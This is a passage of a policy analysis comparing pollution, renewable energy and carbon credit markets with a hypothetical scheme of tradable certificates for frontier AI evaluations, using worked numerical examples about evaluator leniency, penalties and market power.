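Such rules reduce the number of sellers, which can keep prices high. The District of Columbia, for example, has little space for the solar power its law requires, and its solar certificates have stayed expensive. Broader rules have the opposite effect. Maine used to have lower prices than its neighbours because it accepted more kinds of plant material and other organic fuel.

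States also change the rules, which can suddenly make a certificate worthless in one market. The Maryland General Assembly has removed energy from waste and refuse from Tier 1, and Connecticut has decided to exclude landfill gas and some wood-burning plants. Arizona has repealed its standard. An investor in a plant that will run for 25 years therefore has to predict political decisions as well as electricity prices.

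### Voluntary purchases

Companies with no legal obligation to buy RECs also buy them so they can say they use renewable electricity. Some buy certificates alone, while others sign long contracts for the output of a new plant. This demand has grown quickly. Barbose reports that contracts with companies and other large customers accounted for 33% of the renewable capacity added in the United States in 2025.

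Compliance and voluntary buyers can use the same registry, but they can't both use the same certificate. Once a software company has retired a REC to support its own renewable energy claim, an electricity supplier can't use it to meet an RPS. Keeping the two uses separate depends on clear rules for recording each retirement. The nonprofit Center for Resource Solutions warned in *Turning the Page* (2025) that gaps in California's draft guidance could allow double counting between the two markets.

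Voluntary purchases differ from RPS purchases mainly in what sets demand. Under an RPS, the law fixes how many certificates suppliers need, and the buyout payment limits the price. A voluntary buyer chooses how much to buy and what counts as renewable, and can stop at any time. It can also accept certificates from plants that are too old or too far away to qualify for a particular state's RPS, and these certificates are often much cheaper. Balanced certificate accounts do not show whether either kind of purchase leads to more renewable power.

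Companies can profit from the price difference between the two markets. Suppose a company has a contract with a new solar farm whose RECs sell for $40 to suppliers in New England. It can sell those RECs, buy the same number from an old wind farm elsewhere for $3 each, and still claim to have covered its electricity use with renewable certificates. It makes $37 per MWh, and the registry shows no double use because each REC has only one final owner. Barbose estimates that about 20% of the capacity contracted by companies and other large customers since 2000 is certified for a state RPS and could allow such swaps, though not all of these buyers will have made them.

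## How would tradable certificates for AI evaluations work?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for trading AI evaluation certificates. The closest published ideas involve either trading computing power or using markets without a tradable unit. A hypothetical scheme modeled on renewable energy certificates, with invented numbers, can still show where such trading would run into trouble.

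### Permits for computing power

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a cap on the computing power available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need tradable permits for this computing power, and independent evaluations would help set a multiplier on the number each developer needs. For example, a training run that normally requires 1,000 permits might require 800 from a developer with strong safeguards and 1,300 from one with weak safeguards.

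Computing power is convenient to trade because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour. But the multiplier depends on an evaluator's judgement. If permits cost $50,000 each, the difference between 800 and 1,300 permits would be worth $25 million, and a developer could try to gain it by improving its safeguards or by choosing a more lenient evaluator. Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, but accepts that computing power isn't the same as harm and that developers might split up training runs to stay below the threshold.

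*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, uses permits on a larger scale, to slow AI down rather than to pay for evaluations. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, countries cap and trade computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds fund a dividend to citizens.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have a different aim again. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers the computing power that companies use to run models for customers, and gives each company free allowances:

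allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computation the company performs, the benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor lets the government adjust the result. Efficient companies have allowances left over to save or sell. In the accompanying model, an operation costs *a*, an allowance for one operation costs *b*, and *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. A company performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations without the scheme and (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) with it. If *k* is 1 and *b* equals *a*, the company cuts its computation by about 29%.

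The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the second formula, so in this model only their price changes a company's behaviour. Bornstein and Bedi treat that price as given. Because a company's allocation grows with its output, the scheme doesn't firmly cap the total number of allowances. Price would matter just as much in a market for evaluation certificates, where it would depend on the cheapest work the rules accept.

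*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) uses the word "market" more broadly and discusses insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' checks on companies. A good audit can reassure a company's customers and investors, but it doesn't give the company a certificate to sell to a competitor.

### Designing the certificate

Suppose a law made every large frontier developer retire one certificate for each $100 million it spent on AI during the year. If developers A, B and C spent $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion, they would owe 200, 100 and 50 certificates.

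Spending is only one possible basis. Training compute is easier to measure, but a developer with very efficient methods would owe little for a dangerous model. If the basis were revenue, a laboratory with nothing on sale yet would owe nothing. A proposal in Lawfare for making developers share the cost of a catastrophe would estimate each company's riskiness from its compute, the size of its models and its revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimates the riskiness of American banks to set their charges. This formula is harder to avoid than any single measure, but it probably reflects a company's size better than the danger it poses.

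The evaluator would have the role that a wind farm has in a market for renewable energy certificates. It would examine a model, send the evidence to a registry supervised by the regulator, and receive certificates to sell. Neither evaluators nor developers should issue certificates, because evaluators would profit from extra sales and developers from lower prices. The registry would need staff who can judge test logs, and the power to void a certificate if the evaluation later proves to be poor.

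Evaluators also need access to models. If developers could refuse it, most certificates would come from tests of models with public weights, which anyone can test without permission, and few from tests of unreleased models, where testing may matter most. The law would have to give accredited evaluators a right of access and ration it, since no developer can host everyone who wants certificates to sell.

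The scheme does have one advantage over today's contracts. If an evaluator examines A's model and sells the certificates to B, its fee doesn't come from the company it examined. B has no reason to want a flattering report on a competitor, and might even prefer a harsh one. But A could still pay its own evaluator by privately agreeing to buy the certificates from its own evaluation, so the registry would have to auction them all.

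#### What one certificate stands for

| Unit | What the registry counts | How a seller could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation | Finished reports | Split one evaluation into ten small ones |
| An amount of effort | Staff hours or money spent | Work slowly or inflate the bill |
| A graded result | Effort, adjusted for the quality of the work | Prepare for the grader's checks and neglect everything else |

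Earlier proposals for AI rules have used effort as a measure. *Safety standards: a framework for AI regulation* gives the example of a laboratory whose model can replicate itself autonomously. Before deploying the model, the laboratory would have to spend at least 5% of the training cost on information security audits over one month. Breslav (2023) similarly suggested rewarding evaluators in proportion to a model's training cost or computing power.

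A regulator can check spending against invoices, but the same money can buy a thorough audit or a superficial one. Hours become a worse measure as AI agents do more of the reading, because an evaluator that automated its work would earn fewer certificates for the same findings. Grades are therefore hard to avoid, and they must measure the quality of the work rather than the verdict. Otherwise, evaluators would have a financial reason to pass or fail models.

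Suppose one certificate stands for 1,000 hours of expert work that meets a set standard. The three developers would need 350,000 hours a year, or about 200 full-time people, which is a large share of the field's few hundred specialists.

#### When it expires

Certificates should expire, because developers could otherwise meet next year's duty with surplus work on last year's models. Proof that somebody did 1,000 hours of work remains accurate even though findings about a model can go out of date within weeks. The law might let a developer save certificates for one extra year, up to a tenth of what it owes.

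A buyout payment could cap the certificate price, as it does in electricity, and the money could go into a fund for evaluations. The payment would have to exceed the cost of rigorous evaluation. If rigorous evaluation cost $400,000 per certificate and the buyout were $300,000, a developer that only wanted to comply would never pay for rigorous evaluation.

### A sound evaluation of the wrong model

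Evaluations aren't interchangeable in the way that megawatt-hours are, because a sound evaluation of A's model doesn't make B's model safe.

*Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) asks why trading is so common in environmental law and so rare elsewhere. Trading works best when the harm is the same whatever its source, regulators can measure it, companies' costs differ widely, the market has many participants, and there are few moral objections or market failures. Carbon dioxide meets all these conditions. AI evaluation probably meets only the cost condition. Measurement is a particular problem because an ordinary mandate requires the regulator to confirm that an evaluation took place, while trading also requires it to measure how much the work was worth.

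If harm depends on its source, trading can create a hot spot, where damage builds up even though the total stays within the limit. Weisbach gives the example of a toxic chemical that is safe up to 50 units in any area. Two plants in different areas are each allowed to emit 50 units, but they trade until one emits 75 and the other 25. The total is still 100, but the area around the first plant is no longer safe.

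Something similar could happen with faults in AI models. Suppose that A's and B's models each have one serious fault, and that each certificate's worth of work on a model has an independent 5% chance of finding its fault. With 50 certificates' worth of work on each model, the chance of missing its fault is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If trading moves half of A's work to B's model, the chance of missing B's fault falls to 2%, but the chance of missing A's rises to 28%. The expected number of missed faults nearly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, although evaluators do the same total amount of work.

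The cheapest work is sometimes also the most needed. Trading in sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, didn't create the hot spots that analysts had feared in the eastern United States, downwind of certain Midwestern power plants. Those plants were old and among the cheapest to replace with cleaner technology. With AI, costs would probably steer evaluators away from the work that is most needed. The most capable new model is likely to need the tightest security and the newest tests, so evaluators with certificates to sell would prefer to work on easier models.

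An evaluation of developer A's model also benefits other developers. Evaluators can reuse a new biology test on other models, and a trick that gets past A's safeguards may also work on developer B's. These shared benefits are a good reason to require all developers to help pay for evaluation work in general. Tradable certificates suit that requirement, but not a requirement that each developer have its own model examined.

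Weisbach finds a related problem with tradable "safety credits" for workplaces. An employer that exceeded its safety target could sell credits to one that fell short. The buyer's workers might not know they were in more danger. Publishing every purchase would help, because the workers could then ask for higher pay. Publication would help less in AI, where most of the people at risk are outsiders with little bargaining power.

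But Weisbach also warns against rejecting trading for a defect that the alternatives share. The Illinois audit may not involve testing a model, so adding certificates to it would not remove any existing safeguard. Certificates would do harm if a legislature accepted them in place of an examination that developers already have to undergo.

### A minimum for each model

A legislature could combine the two duties. Every new model would need a minimum amount of evaluation that its developer couldn't replace with certificates, and developers could meet the rest of their quotas by trading. Weisbach describes a similar system for pollution, in which regulators block any trade that would make a place too polluted. Regulators have to model the effects of each trade, which slows the market down. An AI registry would only have to count how much work evaluators had done on each model.

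How much is left to trade depends on the size of the minimum. If the work behind each certificate has a 5% chance of finding a fault, a model needs about 45 certificates' worth of work for a 90% chance of finding one. If each of the three developers releases two models a year, each developer needs about 90 certificates a year.

| Developer | Quota from spending | Minimum for two models | Left to trade |
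|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 0 |

C's minimum is higher than its quota, so C has to pay for 40 more certificates' worth of work than the spending formula requires. Only 120 certificates remain tradable, and A has to buy 110 of them, so there is hardly any market. A minimum of ten per model would leave 290 to trade, but the fault would be found in evaluations only 40% of the time.

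A minimum that protects the public well therefore leaves little to trade. This matters little, because examining each model is the more valuable part of the hybrid. The tradable part could fund work that no single developer has much reason to pay for, such as inventing new tests, repeating other evaluators' work and examining models with public weights.

The hybrid would require the law to specify when an update to a model needs a new minimum evaluation. Developers should complete the minimum evaluation before release, but could have until the end of the year to obtain tradable certificates. Because each developer would again pay for the evaluation of its own model, the regulator should assign the evaluator.

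Evaluators would also tend to fill the tradable half with the cheapest work, such as automated question sets. Separate classes of certificate for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would prevent this, as solar tiers do in electricity law, but they would divide an already small market.

### How lenient work sets the price

Now suppose there is no minimum, and the three developers can meet their whole duty of 350 certificates by trading. In this invented example, rigorous work costs an evaluator $400,000 per certificate and lenient work costs $100,000. Both kinds count equally, and lenient evaluators can supply all 350.

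Competition among the lenient evaluators would push the price down to about $100,000. At that price, a rigorous evaluator would lose $300,000 on every sale. The developers would spend $35 million instead of $140 million, none of it on rigorous evaluations.

A shortage of lenient evaluators would help only for a while. If they could supply just 250 certificates, developers would have to buy the other 100 from rigorous evaluators, and the price of every certificate would rise to $400,000. The lenient evaluators would then make $300,000 on each sale, or $75 million in total, which would encourage them to expand and others to join them.

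In most markets, buyers prevent this because they care about what they get. Weisbach contrasts someone buying a bicycle with a landowner buying credits for protected habitat, who has no particular reason to care if the habitat is poor. A developer that buys certificates only to satisfy the law is more like the landowner. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects a market of AI auditors to favor speed and low cost over safety for much the same reason.

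### Catching lenient evaluators

The regulator can make leniency more expensive by voiding certificates and penalising the seller. If it voids a lenient certificate with probability *p*, and the seller then loses *F*, the expected cost of lenient work is $100,000 + *pF*. Rigorous work pays only when

*pF* > $300,000.

If *F* is $3 million, the regulator has to catch more than one lenient certificate in ten. If the seller only had to refund a $400,000 price, the regulator would have to catch more than three in four.

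Penalties in other industries are often too small to deter lenient certification. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. If an evaluator lost that much on every voided certificate, the regulator would have to catch about 40% of the lenient ones. A single fine of that size would hardly matter to an evaluator that had saved $30 million by selling 100 lenient certificates.

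Delay weakens a penalty too. Scholl argues that credit-rating agencies had little to fear before the 2008 crash because penalties would take about a decade to arrive. At 10% interest, losing $3 million in ten years is equivalent to losing about $1.2 million today, which raises the detection rate needed for deterrence from 10% to 26%.

Even 10% may be hard to reach, because the regulator has to choose the right certificate to check and then recognise that the work was lenient. If it repeats 20% of the work and each repeat exposes leniency 60% of the time, *p* is 12%, slightly more than needed. If each repeat exposes leniency only 40% of the time, *p* is 8%, and leniency is profitable. The regulator will also void some rigorous work by mistake. If *q* is the probability of that, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > $300,000. With *p* at 12% and *q* at 3%, *F* has to exceed about $3.3 million.

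Repeating a fifth of the work would mean checking 70 certificates a year. If each check cost $200,000, the total would be $14 million, or $40,000 for every certificate sold.

Most evaluators are small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and many couldn't pay a large penalty. An evaluator with $5 million couldn't cover the loss on two voided certificates. The law could require evaluators to post a bond, although this would keep out some small specialists. Bornstein and Bedi mention a similar deposit for developers, returned with interest if their model caused no safety problems for a set time.

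Alternatively, developers could be required to replace voided certificates and pay the penalty themselves. They have the money, and would have a reason to check an evaluator's quality before buying. But they would also have a reason to obstruct any repeat test that might void a certificate they had already used.

### Weighting certificates by quality

The registry could make poor certificates count for less instead of voiding them. Pollution markets sometimes do something similar with trading ratios, under which a company may need more than one credit to offset one unit of pollution.

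A modest discount could make matters worse. If a lenient certificate counted for half of a rigorous one, developers would pay $200,000 in lenient work for each full unit, still half the cost of rigorous work, so they would buy 700 lenient certificates instead of 350. Rigorous work would be competitive only if the weight were below a quarter, because lenient work costs a quarter as much.

The registry would also have to distinguish rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. Suppose it tests them with planted faults, giving full weight to evaluators that find at least 80% of them and a weight of 0.1 to the rest. As in the earlier example, assume that a rigorous evaluator finds 90% of faults on average and a lenient one finds 60%. Some lenient evaluators would pass by luck, which lowers the average cost of leniency.

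| Planted faults per evaluator | Lenient evaluators that pass | Average cost of a full unit, lenient | Average cost of a full unit, rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | $250,000 | $430,000 |
| 10 | 17% | $400,000 | $430,000 |
| 20 | 5% | $690,000 | $420,000 |

Leniency is still much cheaper with five faults and slightly cheaper with ten. Rigour is clearly cheaper only with 20. So quality weights could work, but a registry that graded evaluators after a handful of tests would mostly give official approval to lenient work.

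The registry could also give more weight to evaluations of riskier models, which would reduce the hot-spot problem by drawing evaluators towards those models. But it would need to identify the riskiest models before anyone had examined them properly.

### A market with about five buyers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, while the European Union's carbon market covers about 11,000 sources of pollution. The market for AI evaluation is so small that a single buyer can influence the price.

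In the invented example, A needs 57% of all certificates. It could wait to buy until evaluators, who have salaries to pay, accepted a lower price. It could also buy more than it needs. If evaluators can produce only 350 certificates and A buys 220, B and C will be 20 short. At a buyout payment of $600,000 per missing certificate, the shortage would cost them $12 million, while A could use its 20 spare certificates the following year. The one-tenth limit on saving certificates wouldn't prevent this, so the registry would also need to limit how many a developer can hold.

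A's size would also weaken the separation between an evaluator and the company it examines. An evaluator that criticised A's model could lose A as a buyer for all its other certificates. The registry could hide sellers' names at auction, but then buyers could not choose evaluators by quality.

Secret prices would make any of these problems harder to notice. Weisbach reports that the US road safety regulator publishes the volume of trades in car fuel economy credits but not the price. An AI registry should publish both. A price near $100,000 would be an early warning that lenient evaluations were becoming the norm.

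With so few companies paying, a legislature could raise the same money without a market. A levy of 0.4% of AI spending would collect $80 million from A, $40 million from B and $20 million from C, enough to fund the rigorous work behind 350 certificates. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) suggests a mutual insurer that would put frontier developers' own money at risk, enforce standards and pool safety research. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

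Trading would add a public price and a way for new evaluators to earn money without first winning a grant. But someone has to grade the work under either system, and a fund isn't obliged to buy from the cheapest seller. Trading systems are also expensive to design and run, which Weisbach considers one reason they are rare outside environmental law, where more money is usually at stake. For a $140 million market with few buyers, the levy looks like the better choice. Certificates would make more sense if the duty to fund evaluations covered hundreds of companies, including businesses that build products on frontier models, and if the registry had already shown it could grade evaluators reliably.

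## Do certificate markets track what they certify?

Nobody trades certificates for AI evaluations yet, so evidence on whether such certificates would track good work has to come from pollution and energy markets. Those markets have worked best where an instrument measures the certified quantity directly, and worst where somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the certificate.

### Sulphur dioxide allowances

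In 1990, Congress created a market to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. Each allowance lets a plant emit one ton, and every plant has to surrender enough allowances each year to cover its emissions. The limits took effect in 1995 for 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-fired plants, and in 2000 for nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants.

Monitors in a coal plant's chimney measure the concentration of the gas and the volume flowing past, which together give the emissions for each hour. The plant reports these figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regularly tests its monitors against a separate method. If a monitor breaks down, the plant has to fill the gap with an estimate. The rules make that estimate less favourable the more often the monitor has failed, so the plant has little to gain from a faulty monitor.

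A plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions automatically owes a fine, which Congress set at $2,000 a ton and linked to inflation, and also loses allowances from a later year. Allowances cost about $200 or less for most of the 1990s, so buying them was much cheaper than breaking the law. In 1995, every unit in the programme complied, and together they emitted about 5.3 million tons and had allowances for 8.7 million.

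Schmalensee and Stavins (2013) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power plants' SO2 emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation grew by 25%. This is a comparison over time, not an experiment, and the market was not the only cause of the fall. Ellerman and Montero (1998) found that emissions had already been falling before 1995, mainly because cheaper rail transport let Midwestern plants burn low-sulphur coal from the western states.

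That finding matters for judging the policy, but it doesn't make the allowances any less accurate. An allowance permits a plant to emit one measured ton, and the number of allowances limits total emissions regardless of why plants cut them. The EPA needs to know how much a plant emitted, but not how much it would have emitted without the market.

### Renewable energy certificates

A REC can accurately record generation and still mislead people about the effect of buying it, because meters and registries can't show whether the plant would have generated the same power anyway.

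#### What state standards caused

In *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?*, Greenstone and Nath (2021) used data from 1990 to 2015 to compare states that adopted renewable portfolio standards with states that had not, before and after adoption. They also calculated how much additional renewable power the laws required. New Hampshire's standard, for example, required renewables to cover 11.5% of generation seven years after adoption, but renewable plants had already provided 7.5% before the law passed, so the law required only four percentage points more.

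Seven years after states adopted renewable electricity requirements, the average requirement was 5.6%, but only 2.2% after Greenstone and Nath subtracted generation that predated the laws. Existing output could therefore have covered about 60% of the certificates. This calculation is rough because some states restrict certificates to new plants, but it suggests that the number of retired certificates greatly overstates how much renewable generation the laws added.

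The paper nevertheless estimates that carbon dioxide emissions were 10–25% lower after seven years, and that retail electricity prices were 11% higher. The implied cost is $60 to $300 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. These cuts are two to six times what the extra renewable power would have achieved by replacing coal one for one. Greenstone and Nath think the standards also changed which fossil-fuel plants ran, but the gap could also mean that the comparison picked up the effect of something else.

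The estimate depends on the method. A simple comparison of states gives a fall of about 3%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The larger figures come from grouping states that trade certificates and adjusting for electricity exports, because one state's law can reduce emissions in another. The abstract of another version of the paper gives a range of 8–17% and describes the emission results as sensitive to specification.

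In the online appendix to *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, Feldman and Levinson repeated part of the analysis from a 2020 version. Across groups of states that share a certificate market, they found that emissions were about 9% lower after seven years. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about a 22% fall to a 5% rise.

In their own analysis, Feldman and Levinson subtracted older generation and allowed for trade between states. They found that the standards had a small or insignificant effect on wind and solar generation. Greenhouse gas emissions seemed to fall, but some of the results were fragile or implausible, so they were reluctant to credit the standards. They also note that renewable generation grew faster than the laws required in four of six US regions between 2000 and 2020. Some of that growth might have been preparation for stricter targets, but some plants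 were probably profitable without the standards.

Other researchers are more positive. Feldman and Levinson note that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory associates about half of the growth in US renewable power since 2000 with state standards. That half may include plants that would have been built anyway. Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald analysed state data from 1990 to 2019 and found that wind capacity rose after the average state adopted a standard, according to NBER's summary of their work, *How Much Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Promote Green Electricity?*

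The energy researcher Jesse Jenkins criticised a 2019 draft of the Greenstone and Nath paper in Axios' *Renewable portfolio standards have delivered cheaper renewable energy* (2019). Jenkins objected to averaging 29 very different policies and doubted that the draft could separate their effects from those of other changes, since many states adopted standards while reorganising their electricity markets. The 2021 version controls for market reorganisation and several other policies. It still leaves out one benefit Jenkins stressed, that early demand for wind and solar power may have made both cheaper for everyone.

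The price estimate is also disputed. In *Renewables and Electricity Affordability*, Argosino and Knittel (2025) found that state standards were correlated with lower residential prices in 25 years of data. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Renewables Lower Electricity Prices?* reports that a Berkeley Lab study covering 2019–2024 linked stricter standards to a small price increase. Meters can measure electricity to within half a per cent, but after three decades of certificate trading, economists still disagree about how much renewable electricity the certificates caused to be generated.

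#### What companies claim

Companies that voluntarily buy renewable energy certificates (RECs) can report zero emissions for the electricity those certificates cover. In 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined 115 companies with approved climate targets, which together reported a 31% fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. About two-thirds of that fall came from certificates that probably didn't lead to any more renewable power. Excluding those certificates, emissions fell by about 10%, mostly because electricity grids were getting cleaner.

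The researchers relied on earlier research finding that certificate prices are usually too low and uncertain to influence investment, rather than tracing what each certificate's buyer had paid for. An old Norwegian hydroelectric plant, for instance, can sell cheap certificates to a company elsewhere in Europe and carry on generating as before. If some of the certificates they disregarded did help to finance new plants, the 10% figure is too low.

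Bjørn and colleagues treated certificates from power purchase agreements differently. Under these contracts, a company commits to buying electricity and certificates from a particular plant for ten years or more, and the developer can use that promised income to get a construction loan. The certificate may look the same in a registry as one from the Norwegian dam, so an outsider has to read the contract to tell them apart.

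A follow-up paper, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), recalculated the emissions of 206 companies under three stricter rules. Certificates would count only if they came from a nearby, fairly new plant under a long-term purchase agreement. The companies' combined emissions reduction would shrink only from 21% to 17%, but the share behind on their targets in 2022 would rise from 28% to 50%. A few companies would look better because they had been replacing weak certificates with stronger ones.

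Accounting rules already provide a partial check by having companies report two emissions figures, one based on the average emissions of their local grid and one based on what they bought. *Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025, the median local-grid figure among S&P 500 companies fell by about 39%, while the median purchase-based figure fell by about 59%. Part of that gap may reflect long-term contracts that financed new plants, so it doesn't measure false claims. But a reader who saw only the purchase-based figure would get a much more favorable impression.

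#### Rewriting the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, has been trying to tighten its electricity rules since 2022. Under its main proposal, large organisations would have to match their electricity use in each hour with certificates for power generated in that hour, somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. A company couldn't, for example, cover its use on a winter night with certificates from a solar farm at noon.

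About 1,100 people and organisations from 56 countries responded to a consultation that ended in January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both changes, especially among companies and industry groups. These two groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, and many of them or their clients would bear the costs, so the low support is better evidence that the changes would be politically difficult than that they are a bad idea.

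Google has argued for the proposal's stricter rules, but there is a serious argument against them. In pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026), Mike Nolan of the energy company Schneider Electric warns that hourly data isn't available everywhere and that most corporate buyers lack the staff to use it. Strict rules might discourage the long-term contracts that do finance new plants.

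In July 2026, the Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several alternative ways to report electricity purchases. The organisation also announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* reports that consultation on the full draft is now planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for late 2028. Under one model being considered, companies would report physical emissions, certificate purchases, and the estimated effect of their actions in separate statements.

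Some organisations are moving sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate goals, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

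Hourly matching would make a renewable energy certificate (REC) a more precise record of when and where a plant generated power, but it wouldn't show whether the purchase caused the generation. An old dam near the buyer could still earn certificates for power generated at the right hour. Some respondents to the consultation therefore wanted to limit companies' claims to newer projects.

### Carbon credits

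A carbon credit represents one ton of greenhouse gas that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project's developer estimates a baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project, and subtracts the emissions that occurred. Nobody can observe the baseline, so a developer can earn more credits by overstating it.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It included only studies that used an experiment, a credible comparison group or scientific benchmarks. The projects and methods it covered account for 972 million credits, about a fifth of the credits issued by the main programmes. About 812 million of these, or 84%, probably didn't represent real emission reductions.

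| Project type | Credits matched by real reductions | How a project could earn too many credits |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | None detected | Investors would have built the wind farm anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | None detected | The owner was already cutting fewer trees than average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Surveys overstate how much people use the new stove |
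| Destruction of sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% | The plant produces more of the gas in order to destroy it |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | The developer compares the forest with an area that is losing trees faster |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | The plant produces more of the gas in order to destroy it |

The American forest projects illustrate the baseline problem. Suppose the average forest in a region holds 100 tons of carbon per hectare, and one owner's forest already holds 120. If the rules use the regional average as the baseline, the owner can claim credits for 20 tons per hectare without changing anything. A study of 90 forest projects found that the enrolled land had long been harvested more lightly than the land used to set the baseline.

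Measuring more of a project directly helps credits match what the project achieves. In a trial in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random. Firewood use did not fall significantly, and 40% of the households with a new stove kept using the old one. Of the main methods for crediting cookstoves, the one that meters stove or fuel use carried the lowest risk of issuing too many credits.

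Even with an accurate meter, certificates can mislead if the seller can change the baseline. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian chemical plants increased their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once destroying those gases earned credits. The plants destroyed the gas they measured, but they produced some of it only because of the credits.

Before the registries issued the credits, approved third parties audited these projects to check whether the developers had followed the crediting programme's method. Probst and colleagues blame many of the excess credits on methods that let developers make unrealistic assumptions or choose favourable data. An honest auditor could approve a project that used such a method, for the same reason that an Illinois auditor could pass the lax developer with the threshold of 95.

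The 16% estimate has weaknesses. The projects aren't a random sample of the market, and Probst and colleagues counted a project type as achieving nothing if the studies found no statistically significant effect. Researchers also have to estimate baselines themselves. Two teams assessed the same 26 deforestation projects and arrived at averages of 10.5% and 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both averages are very low, but neither is a sound basis for deciding how many credits to issue for a particular forest.

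Verra, the largest voluntary crediting programme, has disputed some of the deforestation studies, arguing that their comparison areas don't reflect the conditions projects face. It has also been replacing its older methods, so credits issued under the newer ones could be better than the historical average. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) are less hopeful. Their review, *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, attributes offsets' failures to deep-seated problems with the system rather than a few bad projects.

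### Renewable fuel credits

Some sellers in the American market for renewable fuel credits sold credits without making any fuel. Federal law requires refiners and importers to support a certain amount of renewable fuel each year. They comply with credits called renewable identification numbers, which producers generate when they make fuel such as biodiesel. Producers report each batch to the EPA themselves.

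Clean Green Fuel, a Maryland company, sold more than 32 million credits without producing any biodiesel. In Texas, Absolute Fuels generated about 48 million fraudulent credits, and the EPA accused Green Diesel of generating about 60 million more. A single visit to Clean Green Fuel's supposed plant could have exposed its fraud, but the refiners who bought the credits needed only valid-looking numbers for their accounts.

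The EPA made the buyers replace the invalid credits and pay penalties, even if the sellers had deceived them. Buyers then became wary of small producers they didn't know, including honest ones. In 2014, the EPA responded with a voluntary quality assurance programme, in which independent auditors visit plants and check records of raw materials, production and sales. A refiner that unknowingly buys an invalid credit that an auditor verified can avoid a penalty, but someone still has to replace the credit.

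In January 2017, the EPA told Genscape, one of the programme's approved auditors, that it intended to revoke the company's authority to verify credits. Genscape had verified tens of millions of credits from two producers, and those credits turned out to be fraudulent.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much fraud the programme has prevented. A lower fraud rate among verified credits wouldn't be enough to show that the programme prevents fraud, because honest producers have less to fear from an audit and may be more likely to volunteer for one. The programme does give small producers a way to reassure buyers, which was one of its main purposes. But once verification protects buyers from penalties, they have less reason to ask how thorough the auditor was.

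### What the price reveals

A company that buys certificates only to comply with a law will choose the cheapest ones that satisfy it, so the price depends on how many such certificates exist and how many companies need them.

A certificate can lose almost all its market value while remaining accurate. The price of sulphur dioxide allowances rose above $1,000 a ton in late 2005 and fell below a dollar by 2012, after court decisions and new regulations had made the old allowances nearly useless. The harm done by a ton of sulphur dioxide had not fallen a thousandfold, and the emissions measurements were equally good at both prices.

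Renewable energy certificates can also be cheap for several reasons. If old plants can meet a whole standard, Greenstone and Nath expect competition to push the price towards zero. If the price of a certificate falls from $40 to $5, wind turbines may have become much cheaper, which would be good news. But a state may instead have weakened its standard by accepting old dams, or legislators may have frozen the target. The price alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

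Buyers pay attention to quality when a bad certificate can cost them money. Suppose a buyer pays *P* for a certificate it is sure of. A doubtful certificate has a probability *v* of being void, in which case the buyer must pay *R* for a replacement and a penalty of *F*. The most it should pay for the doubtful certificate is

*P* − *v*(*R* + *F*).

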